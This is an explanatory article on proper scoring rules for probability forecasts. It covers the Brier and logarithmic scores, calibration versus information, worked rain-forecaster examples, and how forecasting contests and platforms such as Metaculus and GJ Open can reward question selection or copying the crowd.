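# Honest but uninformed: what proper scoring rules can and cannot tell about a forecaster

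## Forecasts, scores and three ways a forecast can go wrong

A probability forecast gives the chance of an uncertain event as a number between 0 and 1. A meteorologist might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, or a bank analyst a 2% chance that a borrower defaults this year. Such forecasts are hard to check because a single outcome almost never refutes them. A dry day tomorrow would not prove the meteorologist wrong, since three in ten days with a 70% forecast should stay dry. Evaluators therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a number to each forecast once the outcome is known, and average these numbers over many forecasts.

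Forecasters usually know which rule an evaluator uses and may adapt to it, so most specialists want the rule to be proper. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) describes a consensus on this across many disciplines. A forecaster's belief is the probability they hold, and their report is the probability they announce. Under a proper rule, forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting their belief. Under a strictly proper rule, they should expect a worse score from any other report, so a forecaster who cares only about the score has a reason to report their belief. That belief can still be uninformed. For example, someone who has never looked at a weather map can sincerely report a probability of rain tomorrow.

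### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

One of the most common scoring rules goes back to a three-page article from the United States Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, squared the difference between each announced probability and what then happened. For an event with two outcomes, the usual modern form of the Brier score is

(p − x)²

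where p is the report and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A report of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if rain falls and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the day stays dry. Lower is better. Zero goes to a forecaster who was certain and right, 1 to a forecaster who was certain and wrong, and a report of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the weather does. Brier himself added up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

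The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With the sign set so that lower is better, it is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The 70% report scores 0.36 if rain falls and 1.20 if it does not. The score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, likens that forecaster to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

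The logarithmic and Brier scores can rank forecasters differently. MacKay imagines a football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster gave 55% to a Brazilian win and 45% to a draw. Another gave 50% to the win, 30% to the draw and 20% to a loss. The first has the better logarithmic score because they gave the win a higher probability. The second has a slightly better Brier score (0.19 against 0.20, using MacKay's halved version) because they spread the remaining probability more evenly over the other results. This disagreement can't occur with only two possible outcomes, since the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.

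Any single score owes a good deal to luck, so most of the theory deals in expected scores. An expected score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by the chance of its outcome. If rain has a 70% chance and the forecaster says 70%, the expected Brier score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A forecaster deciding what to report can only weight the possible scores by their own belief about rain, and propriety is a guarantee about the resulting average. An evaluator wants the average score the forecaster will actually get, which requires weighting by how often it rains. The two averages can differ greatly, even for an honest forecaster.

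### What a forecaster knows, and how it shows in the record

A forecaster's information set is everything they can condition the forecast on. One person may have only the calendar, while another also has a barometer and this morning's radar picture. The ideal forecast for a given information set is the correct probability of the event given exactly that information, so the same day can have several ideal forecasts. The ideal forecast of rain might be 30% for the person with only the calendar and 95% for the person who has seen the rain band on the radar.

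The base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is at the bottom of this scale. It is the ideal forecast for someone who knows nothing else. Brier's paper gives an example using ten actual Weather Bureau forecasts, in which rain fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster unable to tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 30% every time, scoring 0.21 in the modern form, whereas the actual forecasts scored about 0.095. Brier added that nobody knows the frequency for a coming period in advance, so in practice the unskilled forecaster would use the long-run climate record. If that record had suggested 20%, the constant forecast would have scored 0.22. The 0.01 difference comes from knowing that the period as a whole is wetter than usual, which is information beyond the long-run record.

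Calibration is agreement between reported probabilities and the frequencies with which the events then occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them. Real forecasters are often poorly calibrated. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts into five classes by probability and found that rain followed no more than half the time in any class, even the top one, which held forecasts of 80% and above. He concluded that the forecasts bore some relation to the weather but that the forecaster needed to adjust the scale.

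A forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. In a town where rain falls on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. That forecaster lacks resolution, which is how much the frequency of an event differs across the reported probabilities. Suppose a colleague says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and it rains on 10% and 50% of those days respectively. The colleague is equally well calibrated, but the reports now separate drier days from wetter ones. Brier wrote that agreement between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because one must also know how often the forecaster uses the extreme probability classes.

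### Why Brier wanted a score that nobody could play

Brier's motive was practical. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts, and a standing objection was that the forecasts that scored best under an arbitrary system might not be the most useful. A forecaster could either ignore the system or choose forecasts to improve the score, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system". He noted that the temptation was strong because working out how different forecasts would affect the score is often easier than analysing the weather. For example, where rain falls on three days in ten, a forecaster scored on the percentage of correct yes-or-no forecasts can get 70% by saying "dry" every day.

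The word "hedging" is used in two senses. Wilson, writing on forecast verification, uses it to mean giving a probabilistic forecast instead of a definite one, much as a gambler backs more than one horse. Brier's complaint was about a forecaster who announces something other than what they think will occur. An honest 60% is not a hedge in Brier's sense. A forecaster who believes 60% but announces 100% is misreporting, which means announcing a probability that differs from one's belief because one gains by doing so.

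Brier's remedy was a verification scheme that he believed could not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He thought a little experience with it would convince forecasters that they gain nothing by putting down only zeros and ones unless their skill justifies such confidence. Colleagues at the Weather Bureau tried the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. Brier reported that some criticised it at first, partly from misunderstanding and partly, he thought, from disappointment at how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence. That disappointment had little to do with honesty, since it came from finding out how little they knew.

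Yates points out that a scoring rule need not be proper when it is used only to assess how well a collection of forecasts matched events. Propriety matters when forecasters are rewarded for their scores, because they then have a reason to adjust their forecasts for a better score.

Economists know the wider form of this problem as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to a paper on British monetary management that Goodhart gave at its Sydney conference in July 1975. In the wording that Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) repeat in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, a stable pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."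 According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, central banks in the early 1970s targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, but by 1975 the relationship had often broken down, most severely for the chosen measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a general definition that is more useful for forecasting. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. An evaluator's goal is honest, well-informed probabilities, and the proxy may be an average score, a place in a ranking or a certificate of good calibration. Goodhart-style misreporting is misreporting that arises because forecasters are rewarded on such a proxy. For instance, an employer who pays a bonus for calibration alone gives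 a well-informed forecaster a reason to report the base rate and withhold what they know.

If the blog post is right, Goodhart meant his law as a semi-humorous remark based on limited observation, not as a theorem. Whether a measure stops being reliable depends on what people can gain by distorting it. Brier's idea, a quarter of a century earlier, was in effect to choose a measure on which forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they believe. Even so, some Goodhart effects occur without dishonesty. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects on its noise, so an employer who hires the top scorer from a large field selects for luck as well as skill.

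### Three faults behind a bad forecast

A forecaster starts with evidence, forms a belief from it and then reports a forecast. The forecast can go wrong at any of these three stages, and the remedy depends on which one.

A forecaster's report may differ from their belief. A forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely may say 90% because the television station likes a confident presenter. This is misreporting, and to correct it, the evaluator has to change what the forecaster stands to gain.

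A forecaster may also say exactly what they believe but have misused the evidence in forming that belief. Someone who trusts a mediocre instrument as if it never erred will hold beliefs that are too extreme, and it will rain on fewer than 90% of the days to which they give a 90% chance of rain. This is miscalibration, and better incentives for honesty won't fix it because the forecaster is already honest. They need practice, feedback or a correction to their probability scale.

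The remaining fault is missing information. The forecaster reports sincerely and holds a belief that is right for the evidence, but has little evidence. MacKay describes the football tournaments run by the mathematics department at the University of York. He won the first one, in 2010, with back-of-the-envelope estimates, but did much worse once his colleagues began to use data from FIFA and UEFA, the sport's governing bodies. This could have happened even if his method was no worse than before, because his rivals had better information. The story is weak evidence, because MacKay's later calculations suggest that his 2010 win was probably luck. It does show why a forecaster who lacks information needs data, and would gain little from encouragement to be honest or from rescaling the probabilities.

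An evaluator usually sees only reports and outcomes, which don't directly reveal the forecaster's belief or the evidence behind it. One forecaster can also have all three faults at once.

### Four forecasters and the same rain

An invented example helps distinguish the faults. Half of all days are of a wet type, with a 90% chance of rain, and half are of a dry type, with a 10% chance. Rain therefore falls on 50% of days over the year.

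Ann sees nothing that distinguishes one day from another. She knows the base rate and says 50% every time.

Ben has an instrument that identifies the kind of day correctly 75% of the time, for wet and dry days alike. When it indicates a wet day, the chance of rain is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and when it indicates a dry day, the chance is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Ben forecasts 70% or 30% accordingly.

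Carl has the same instrument as Ben but treats its readings as certain. He believes and reports a 90% chance of a wet day when it indicates wet, and 10% when it indicates dry.

Dora can see for herself which kind of day it is. She also says 90% or 10%.

| Forecaster | Evidence | Report | How often rain follows | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | None beyond the base rate | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
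| Ben | Instrument, right on 75% of days | 70% or 30% | 70% or 30% | 0.21 |
| Carl | Same instrument as Ben | 90% or 10% | 70% or 30% | 0.25 |
| Dora | The kind of day itself | 90% or 10% | 90% or 10% | 0.09 |

Ann's score is 0.25 every day. Ben's expected score is 0.21 on his 70% days, as worked out above, and by symmetry it is the same on his 30% days. When Carl says 90%, it rains only 70% of the time, so his expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. When Dora says 90%, the chance of rain is 90%, so her expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Her expected score is still above zero because she knows the kind of day but not whether it will rain.

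All four are honest. Based on his own beliefs, Carl would predict an average Brier score of 0.09 for himself, the same as Dora's. Nobody could tell from the reports alone that he is wrong, because he and Dora announce the same two numbers equally often. The outcomes show that his average is actually the same as that of Ann, who has no instrument. Carl has useful evidence but overstates what it tells him, whereas Ann correctly uses the little evidence she has. They tie only under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, Carl does worse than Ann, with 0.76 against her 0.69.

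## What a strictly proper rule guarantees, and what it leaves open

Carl's honest forecasts scored no better than Ann's. This is compatible with the Brier score being strictly proper, because the proof of that property does not require the forecaster's belief to be accurate.

### The proof for the Brier score

Let p now stand for the probability a forecaster believes, and r for the probability they report. The forecaster expects rain with probability p, which would give a score of (1 − r)², and a dry day with probability 1 − p, which would give r². Their expected score is therefore

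p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not contain r, so the forecaster's choice of report does not affect it. The term (r − p)² is zero if the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so only reporting the belief gives the best expected score. A forecaster who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 60%, and 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 from reporting 90%.

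Small lies carry very small penalties, because the penalty grows with the square of the distortion. Reporting 65% instead of an honest 60% adds only 0.0025 to the expected score. Even a slight outside reason to shade the forecast may outweigh that penalty.

Some rules that look just as sensible are improper. If an evaluator scores forecasts by the distance between report and outcome instead of the squared distance, the expected score is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r. This is a straight line in r, so the best report lies at one end of the scale. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 from saying 60% and 0.40 from saying 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the same rule as a reward equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome, and point out that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

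A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. If an evaluator only counts how often the outcome a forecaster rated more likely occurred, a forecaster who believes 60% can expect the same success rate from any report above 50%. Reporting 60% doesn't lower their expected score, but they have no incentive to choose it over 99%.

### The general form

The same argument works for a whole family of rules. Let H(p) be the score that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. For the Brier score H(p) = p(1 − p), which plots as an arch, with height zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. The arch is strictly concave, meaning that it bends downwards all the way along. Any strictly concave curve H yields a strictly proper rule through the recipe

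score if the event happens = H(r) + (1 − r)H′(r)

score if it does not = H(r) − rH′(r)

where H′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. Weighting these two scores by p and 1 − p gives the forecaster's expected score, H(r) + (p − r)H′(r). This is the height, above the point p, of the straight line that touches the curve at r. Since the curve bends downwards, the line runs above it everywhere except where they touch. A forecaster who reports r = p therefore expects H(p), and one who reports anything else expects a higher, and so worse, score. The vertical gap between line and curve is the divergence, which measures the cost of reporting r while believing p.

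With H(p) = p(1 − p), the recipe returns the Brier scores (1 − r)² and r², and the divergence is (r − p)². The logarithmic score comes from the curve −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), known in information theory as Shannon entropy. Its divergence is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It grows without limit as r approaches zero for an event the forecaster thinks possible.

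Conversely, every strictly proper rule has this form, apart from some technical exceptions involving infinite scores. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956, and with the characterisation for a finite number of outcomes. Leonard Savage gave his own version in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made the characterisation rigorous and extended it to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity. They treat higher scores as better, so their curve is convex, while the one here is concave.

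There are therefore infinitely many strictly proper rules, one for each such curve (ignoring added terms that do not depend on the report). An honest report has the best expected score under all of them, but they differ in how much they penalise each error.

### Whose probability it is

In the proof, p is the probability that the forecaster assigns to rain, and the actual frequency of rain does not appear. Let q be the frequency with which rain follows a given report r. The same algebra shows that the forecaster's average score on those occasions will be q(1 − q) + (r − q)², whatever they believed.

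When Carl's instrument indicates a wet day, his honest report of 90% averages a score of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, not the 0.09 he expects. A dishonest report of 70% would have averaged 0.21, but Carl had no reason to give it, since by his own belief it would have worsened his expected score from 0.09 to 0.13. An honest report can thus do worse than a dishonest one under a strictly proper rule, and the forecaster cannot tell this from their own beliefs.

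The literature defines strict propriety in different ways, which can obscure what it guarantees. Gneiting and Raftery define it by the forecaster's "best judgement". *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) says that the expected score is best when the forecaster predicts the true distribution. Both definitions use the same inequality. When its probabilities are the forecaster's beliefs, the inequality means that the forecaster expects to score best by reporting them honestly. If they are the real frequencies, it shows that nobody can expect to beat a forecaster who reports those frequencies. Neither reading implies that an honest forecaster has the right probabilities.

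Du (2020) observes in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that strict propriety is a property of the formula alone. One can check it without any data or even assuming that a true distribution exists. Knowing that a weather service uses a strictly proper rule therefore reveals nothing about how much its forecasters know.

Gneiting and Raftery also write that scoring rules encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest. The inequality that defines a strictly proper rule supports only the claim about honesty. Care takes effort, and whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much it would improve the score and how much the forecaster values that improvement.

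### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation assumes that the score is the forecaster's entire payoff. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report. So an employer could pay £10 minus £10 times the Brier score. But if a television station also pays a little extra for confident forecasts, the payoff has a new term that depends on r, and the best report is no longer p.

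The forecaster must also aim for the best average score. Someone who mainly wants to avoid one very bad score, or who only wants to finish first, may do better by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

The guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the event, because the algebra holds p fixed while r varies. This is reasonable for rain, but less so for a bank failure. If a published forecast of failure would start a run that made failure certain, a forecaster could report 100% and get a perfect score no matter how sound the bank had been.

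Finally, the forecaster must have a single number p in mind. People who know little about a question often have only a vague range.

### Why better information helps, and when it doesn't

Among forecasters who use their evidence correctly, more information never worsens the expected score. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, proved this for every strictly proper rule. If one information set contains everything in another, the ideal forecast from the larger set has an expected score at least as good as the ideal forecast from the smaller one, and the two tie only if the forecasts always coincide.

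A forecaster who has all of another's evidence and more could ignore the extra evidence and announce the less informed forecast. But the ideal forecast is the correct probability given everything the forecaster knows, so under a strictly proper rule any different announcement has a worse expected score.

Under the Brier score, the improvement equals the average squared difference between the two ideal forecasts. Ben's forecast always differs from Ann's by 0.2, so his expected score is 0.2² = 0.04 better. Dora's always differs by 0.4, so hers is 0.16 better. These are average improvements, and the better informed forecaster can still score worse on any one day. If Ben says 70% and the day stays dry, he scores 0.49 to Ann's 0.25.

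Extra evidence does not improve a forecaster's score if it leaves the chance of the event unchanged, given what the forecaster already knows. Dora would gain nothing from borrowing Ben's instrument, because it is only a noisy indication of the kind of day, which she can already see.

Holzmann and Eulert were concerned with risk management. A bank's 99% value at risk is a loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. One method calculates this figure from the long-run distribution of losses, while another also uses recent market history. If both are correctly specified, both pass the usual check, which counts how often losses exceed the figure. A suitable score can distinguish them, because the method with more information has the better expected score whenever the two methods' figures differ.

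All of this assumes that the forecasters are ideal. Carl has the same instrument as Ben, which lowers his expected score by 0.04, but his overconfidence raises it by the same amount, leaving him level with Ann. If he reported 100% and 0%, his overconfidence would add 0.09 instead, and his expected score would be 0.30, worse than Ann's even though he has strictly more information than she does.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, prove the same ordering for workers on crowdsourced tasks, assuming that they all share a common prior. This means the workers agree beforehand on how the evidence relates to the outcome. Carl would violate that assumption, since he is wrong about how often his instrument errs. Holzmann and Eulert face the difficulty when they turn their theorem into a statistical test for real forecasts. They have to assume that modelling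 and estimation errors hardly affect the scores, an assumption they admit is "rather strong". An evaluator who doesn't know whether the forecasts are close to ideal therefore can't infer the size of an information set from a score.

### Comparing forecasters by what their reports contain

An evaluator can sometimes rank forecasters by how informative their forecasts are without relying on any one score. The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg proposed doing this in 1983, using the idea of sufficiency. One forecaster is sufficient for another if someone who hears only the first forecaster's reports could imitate the second's using only a random device, such as a coin or a die.

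Dora is sufficient for Ben. A listener could take her report, swap "wet" for "dry" or the reverse with a 25% chance, and then announce 70% for wet and 30% for dry. Over many days, the listener's record would have the same pattern of reports and outcomes as Ben's. Nobody could imitate Dora from Ben's reports, because no random device can turn his 75% accuracy about the kind of day into her certainty. Ben is also sufficient for Ann, because a listener can imitate her by ignoring his report and always saying 50%.

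Ben and Carl are each sufficient for the other. A listener can convert Ben's reports into Carl's by replacing 70% with 90% and 30% with 10%, and can convert Carl's into Ben's by doing the reverse. Their reports therefore contain the same information, although Ben's Brier score is 0.21 and Carl's is 0.25.

If one ideal forecaster is sufficient for another, every proper rule gives the first an expected score at least as good as the second's. But sufficiency is only a partial order, so some pairs of forecasters have no ranking. Suppose a fifth forecaster sees the kind of day, as Dora does, but only on one day in four. On those days the forecast is 90% or 10%, and on the rest it is 50%. A listener couldn't imitate this forecaster from Ben's reports, because Ben's readings never justify a 90% forecast. Nor could a listener imitate Ben from the fifth forecaster's reports, because they would have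 to guess the kind of day on three days out of four and would be right only 62.5% of the time overall, against Ben's 75%.

The fifth forecaster and Ben each know something the other doesn't, so it makes little sense to ask which knows more. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.21, which for the fifth forecaster is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.25. Their expected logarithmic scores are 0.601 for the fifth forecaster and 0.611 for Ben, which puts the fifth forecaster slightly ahead. Both are ideal forecasters for the information they have, so miscalibration cannot explain why the two rules differ.

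### When strictly proper rules disagree

All strictly proper rules rank two forecasts of a single yes-or-no event the same way once the outcome is known, but their averages over many events can rank two forecasters differently. Carl and Ann tie on the Brier score, but Carl does worse on the logarithmic score (0.765 against 0.693) because he receives a penalty of 2.30 on each of the three days in ten when he gave only 10% to what happened.

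The two rules can even rank forecasters in opposite orders. If Carl moderates his forecasts to 88% and 12%, his expected Brier score improves to 0.242, which is better than Ann's, but his expected logarithmic score of 0.726 is still worse than hers. These are exact expected scores, so a longer record would only confirm the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel say that such conflicts between imperfect forecasters persist even with infinite data and have to be accepted.

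A theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, helps explain the conflicts. Suppose people must decide each day whether to pay for protection against rain. Each has a cost-loss ratio, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent, and should buy protection whenever the chance of rain exceeds that ratio. For yes-or-no events, a proper rule amounts to a weighted total of the losses these people would suffer by following the forecasts, and rules differ in how much weight they give to each cost-loss ratio.

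A farmer who can spend £20 to prevent a £100 loss should follow Ann. Her 50% forecast leads the farmer to buy protection every day, at a cost of £20 a day. Carl's forecasts lead the farmer to buy it on half of the days, for an average of £10 a day, but rain falls on 30% of the unprotected days, which adds £15 and brings the total to £25. A stallholder who has to spend £50 to prevent the same loss should follow Carl. Under Ann's forecast, the stallholder's average cost is £50 a day whether or not they buy protection. Following Carl costs an average of £40 a day, made up of £25 for protection and £15 in rain losses.

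The Brier score weights all cost-loss ratios equally, and Carl's advantage with people like the stallholder exactly cancels his disadvantage with people like the farmer. The logarithmic score gives more weight to ratios near 0 and 1. Carl's overconfidence hurts him at ratios between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.9, so he falls behind on this score.

Du gives an example in which a continuous quantity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster always announces a curve that is too wide, and another always announces one that is too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast has the better logarithmic score, but the narrow one does better on the continuous ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score that meteorologists often use. They tie on the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. A forecaster who announced the correct curve would beat both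 on all three rules.

Specialists disagree about which scores evaluators should use. Du recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Pic and colleagues endorse using several scores. They stress that strict propriety identifies the best possible forecast but offers no general guarantee about forecasts close to it, and that evaluators usually can't tell whether anyone has reached the best possible score. Waghmare and Ziegel recommend choosing a rule that suits the application.

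Their advice seems most useful for yes-or-no events. Every rule then depends only on the probability given to what happened, so Du's argument is no longer a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. The farmer and the stallholder have good reasons to rank Ann and Carl differently, and an evaluator who knows whether the farmer or the stallholder will use the forecasts can choose a rule that suits that user.

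### Two kinds of 50%

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, and no choice of scoring rule can change that. Suppose one person has tossed a coin thousands of times and knows it is fair. Another knows nothing about the coin's bias and considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, and they get the same score whichever way it lands.

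The two people know quite different things about the coin. If it now came up heads ten times in a row, the first person would still say 50%, while the second would say 11/12, or about 92%. A single probability doesn't show how much new evidence would change the forecast.

One response is to ask for a second-order forecast, which spreads probability over the possible chances of the event. The person with the fair coin would put all the weight on 50%, and the other would spread it evenly from 0% to 100%. The evaluator would then need a rule under which each does best by reporting their own distribution.

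No such rule exists if the evaluator scores the report against a single toss. Each person's overall probability of heads is the average of the chances they consider possible, which is 50% for both. For each of them, the expected score of any second-order report is therefore half its score for heads plus half its score for tails. Both people expect the same score from every report, so the same reports are best for both. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman have proved impossibility results for second-order forecasts in machine learning. The evaluator could learn more by asking about two tosses together. The person who knows the coin is fair gives two heads a probability of 1/4, whereas the other gives it 1/3.

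### Scoring an interval

Some forecasters would rather give an imprecise forecast, which is an interval such as a 60% to 80% chance of rain, without saying which values inside it are more likely. A forecaster with an interval has a range of expected scores for each possible report, so they may be unable to say which report is best.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, adopt a strict test for interval forecasts. An honest interval must do at least as well as any other report under every probability it contains, and strictly better under at least one. They show that no rule meets both requirements, and that the only rules meeting the first are those that give every forecast the same score.

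A forecaster who knows nothing, and whose interval runs from 0% to 100%, shows why. That interval includes both certainty of rain and certainty of no rain, so for honesty to be best, reporting it must score at least as well as any other report whether or not it rains. A forecaster whose interval is 60% to 80% would then always do at least as well by claiming total ignorance. For honesty to be best for this forecaster too, the 60% to 80% report must score just as well as that claim, so the two reports must receive the same score in either case.

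Singh and colleagues describe a similar earlier result, in which Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved that a rule for imprecise forecasts must either weaken the incentive for honesty or allow more precise forecasts to dominate some imprecise ones. A forecaster whose imprecise forecast is dominated would do better to claim more precision than they have. Singh and colleagues also cite later work by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, who warn that such trade-offs can reward false precision.

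Their own solution involves the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker has a method for turning an interval into an action, such as averaging over it or preparing for the worst case. The forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision-maker gains from the action. If the forecaster knows the method in advance, an honest report is optimal, but so are some others. For example, if the decision-maker always takes the midpoint, a forecaster whose interval is 60% to 80% can report 70%, which leads to the same action and payment.

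Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker choose the method at random after receiving the report. Each method weights the ends of the interval differently, and the forecaster knows only the probabilities used in the draw. Every weighting must be possible, so the result might be 62%, 70% or 79%, and misstating either end would lead to the wrong action under some weightings. Under their assumptions, the forecaster then does best only by reporting the true interval.

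Those assumptions are demanding. Every probability must have its own best action, as it might when deciding how much to spend on flood defences. A choice between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home fails this requirement, because 70% and 80% lead to the same action and the same payment. Singh and colleagues describe the decision-maker's set of actions as finite, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement. They also assume that forecasters have no way of their own to settle on a value within the interval, and judge their prospects by whichever weighting the decision-maker draws. A forecaster who privately settles on 70% does best to report only 70%.

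Even a truthful interval is only the forecaster's own view of what they don't know. Carl never doubts his instrument, so he would sincerely report 90% with no interval around it.

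## Contests and platforms that reward something other than the score

A proper rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they want the best expected score on each question, and many want something else. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that organisers rarely pay each forecaster an amount based on their score outside experimental laboratories. Most run contests instead. Netflix offered $1 million to the team that best predicted its users' film ratings. The Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast geopolitical events, gave its top 2% the title "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

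The organisers of such contests usually start with a proper score for each question, then average it, compare it with other people's scores or rank forecasters by it. Any of these steps can change what forecasters are rewarded for. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out how this happens on several platforms, including Metaculus and Good Judgment Open (GJ Open), the public site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Metaculus has since changed its tournament rules, while GJ Open's remain close to those that Sempere and Lawsen criticised.

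### Choosing the questions

Suppose a platform ranks forecasters by their average Brier score and lets them choose which questions to answer. A forecaster who knows an event's probability q and reports it expects a score of q(1 − q). If their average so far is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, any question with a probability between 20% and 80% has an expected score above 0.16. Sempere and Lawsen's first theorem is that this forecaster should skip all such questions, even when they know the probability exactly. If the probability is between 40% and 60%, reporting it is certain to worsen their average. A report of 45%, for example, scores at least 0.2025 whatever happens.

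The fifth rain forecaster can see what kind of day it is on only one day in four. If they answered only on those days, their expected average would improve from 0.21 to 0.09, the same as Dora's. Every report they made could still be honest, but the average would no longer show how much they know.

Comparing each score with the crowd's doesn't solve the problem if the platform then averages the differences. Suppose the crowd gives 5% to an event that a forecaster knows won't happen. Reporting 0% improves on the crowd's score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so this useful correction would lower a good forecaster's average.

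The difficulty disappears if the platform adds up the differences between a forecaster's scores and the crowd's, because a skipped question then counts as zero and any improvement on the crowd helps. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site does this in its challenges, which are themed sets of questions with their own leaderboards. Metaculus does it in its tournaments. The method works only for scores that measure improvement over a baseline, because if a platform added up raw Brier scores, where lower is better, someone who answered nothing would get the best total.

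Summed scores reward activity as well as judgement. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* (2020), an essay by a GJ Open user, points out that a forecaster who beats the crowd can climb the leaderboard by answering more questions, and by answering them as soon as they open. GJ Open still displays a plain average Brier score in large type on each profile, and forecasters can improve that figure by choosing easy questions.

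Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring everyone to answer every question, which takes time and prevents specialisation. They concede that letting people choose some of their questions may direct attention to where it is most useful. The platform could instead enter the crowd's median for anyone who hasn't answered. A bad crowd forecast would then count against people who left it uncorrected, but they would get no credit for forecasting first. The platform could also adjust statistically for each question's difficulty.

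### Copying the crowd

Relative scores can also reward someone for merely copying other forecasters. Suppose three people forecast rain at 50%, 70% and 90%, and a newcomer who knows nothing about the weather repeats their mean, 70%. If it rains, the three score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117, and the newcomer scores 0.09. If it stays dry, they average 0.517 and the newcomer scores 0.49. The newcomer beats their average score by 0.027 either way.

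That margin is the variance of the three reports, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. For any crowd,

average of the crowd's Brier scores = Brier score of the mean report + variance of the reports.

Sempere and Lawsen prove in their fourth theorem that someone who copies the mean forecast always does at least as well as the average entrant, and that the advantage grows as the entrants disagree more. The copier may be honest, since a person with no other evidence may sincerely adopt the crowd's view. But the relative score makes copiers look informed even though they add nothing to what the crowd already knew, so an evaluator needs a different measure of what a forecaster adds. Sempere and Lawsen also argue that copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to react to news, because people who copy on many questions seldom go back to update.

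Metaculus calculated that a bot copying the crowd would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won around 15% of the prize pool. Many of its tournament questions now have an opening period during which the site hides the crowd's forecast. A bot that reports 50% during that period scores poorly.

Copying the crowd's forecast can still raise a forecaster's score once the hidden period ends. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a Peer score, which is the forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average logarithmic score of everyone else on the question. Higher is better. The crowd's forecast tends to have a positive Peer score, so a forecaster who copies it can expect one too. Metaculus prevents this on questions where it uses a "spot" score, which normally counts only the forecast standing when the site reveals the crowd's view.

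GJ Open compares forecasters with the crowd's median score instead of its mean. On a yes-or-no question, the forecaster with the median report also has the median score. Anyone who copies the median report therefore gets a relative score of zero (or slightly better if the crowd has an even number of members), about the same as for skipping the question. The graph that GJ Open shows its users plots the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts. Copying that mean could still improve a forecaster's relative score if recent forecasts are better informed.

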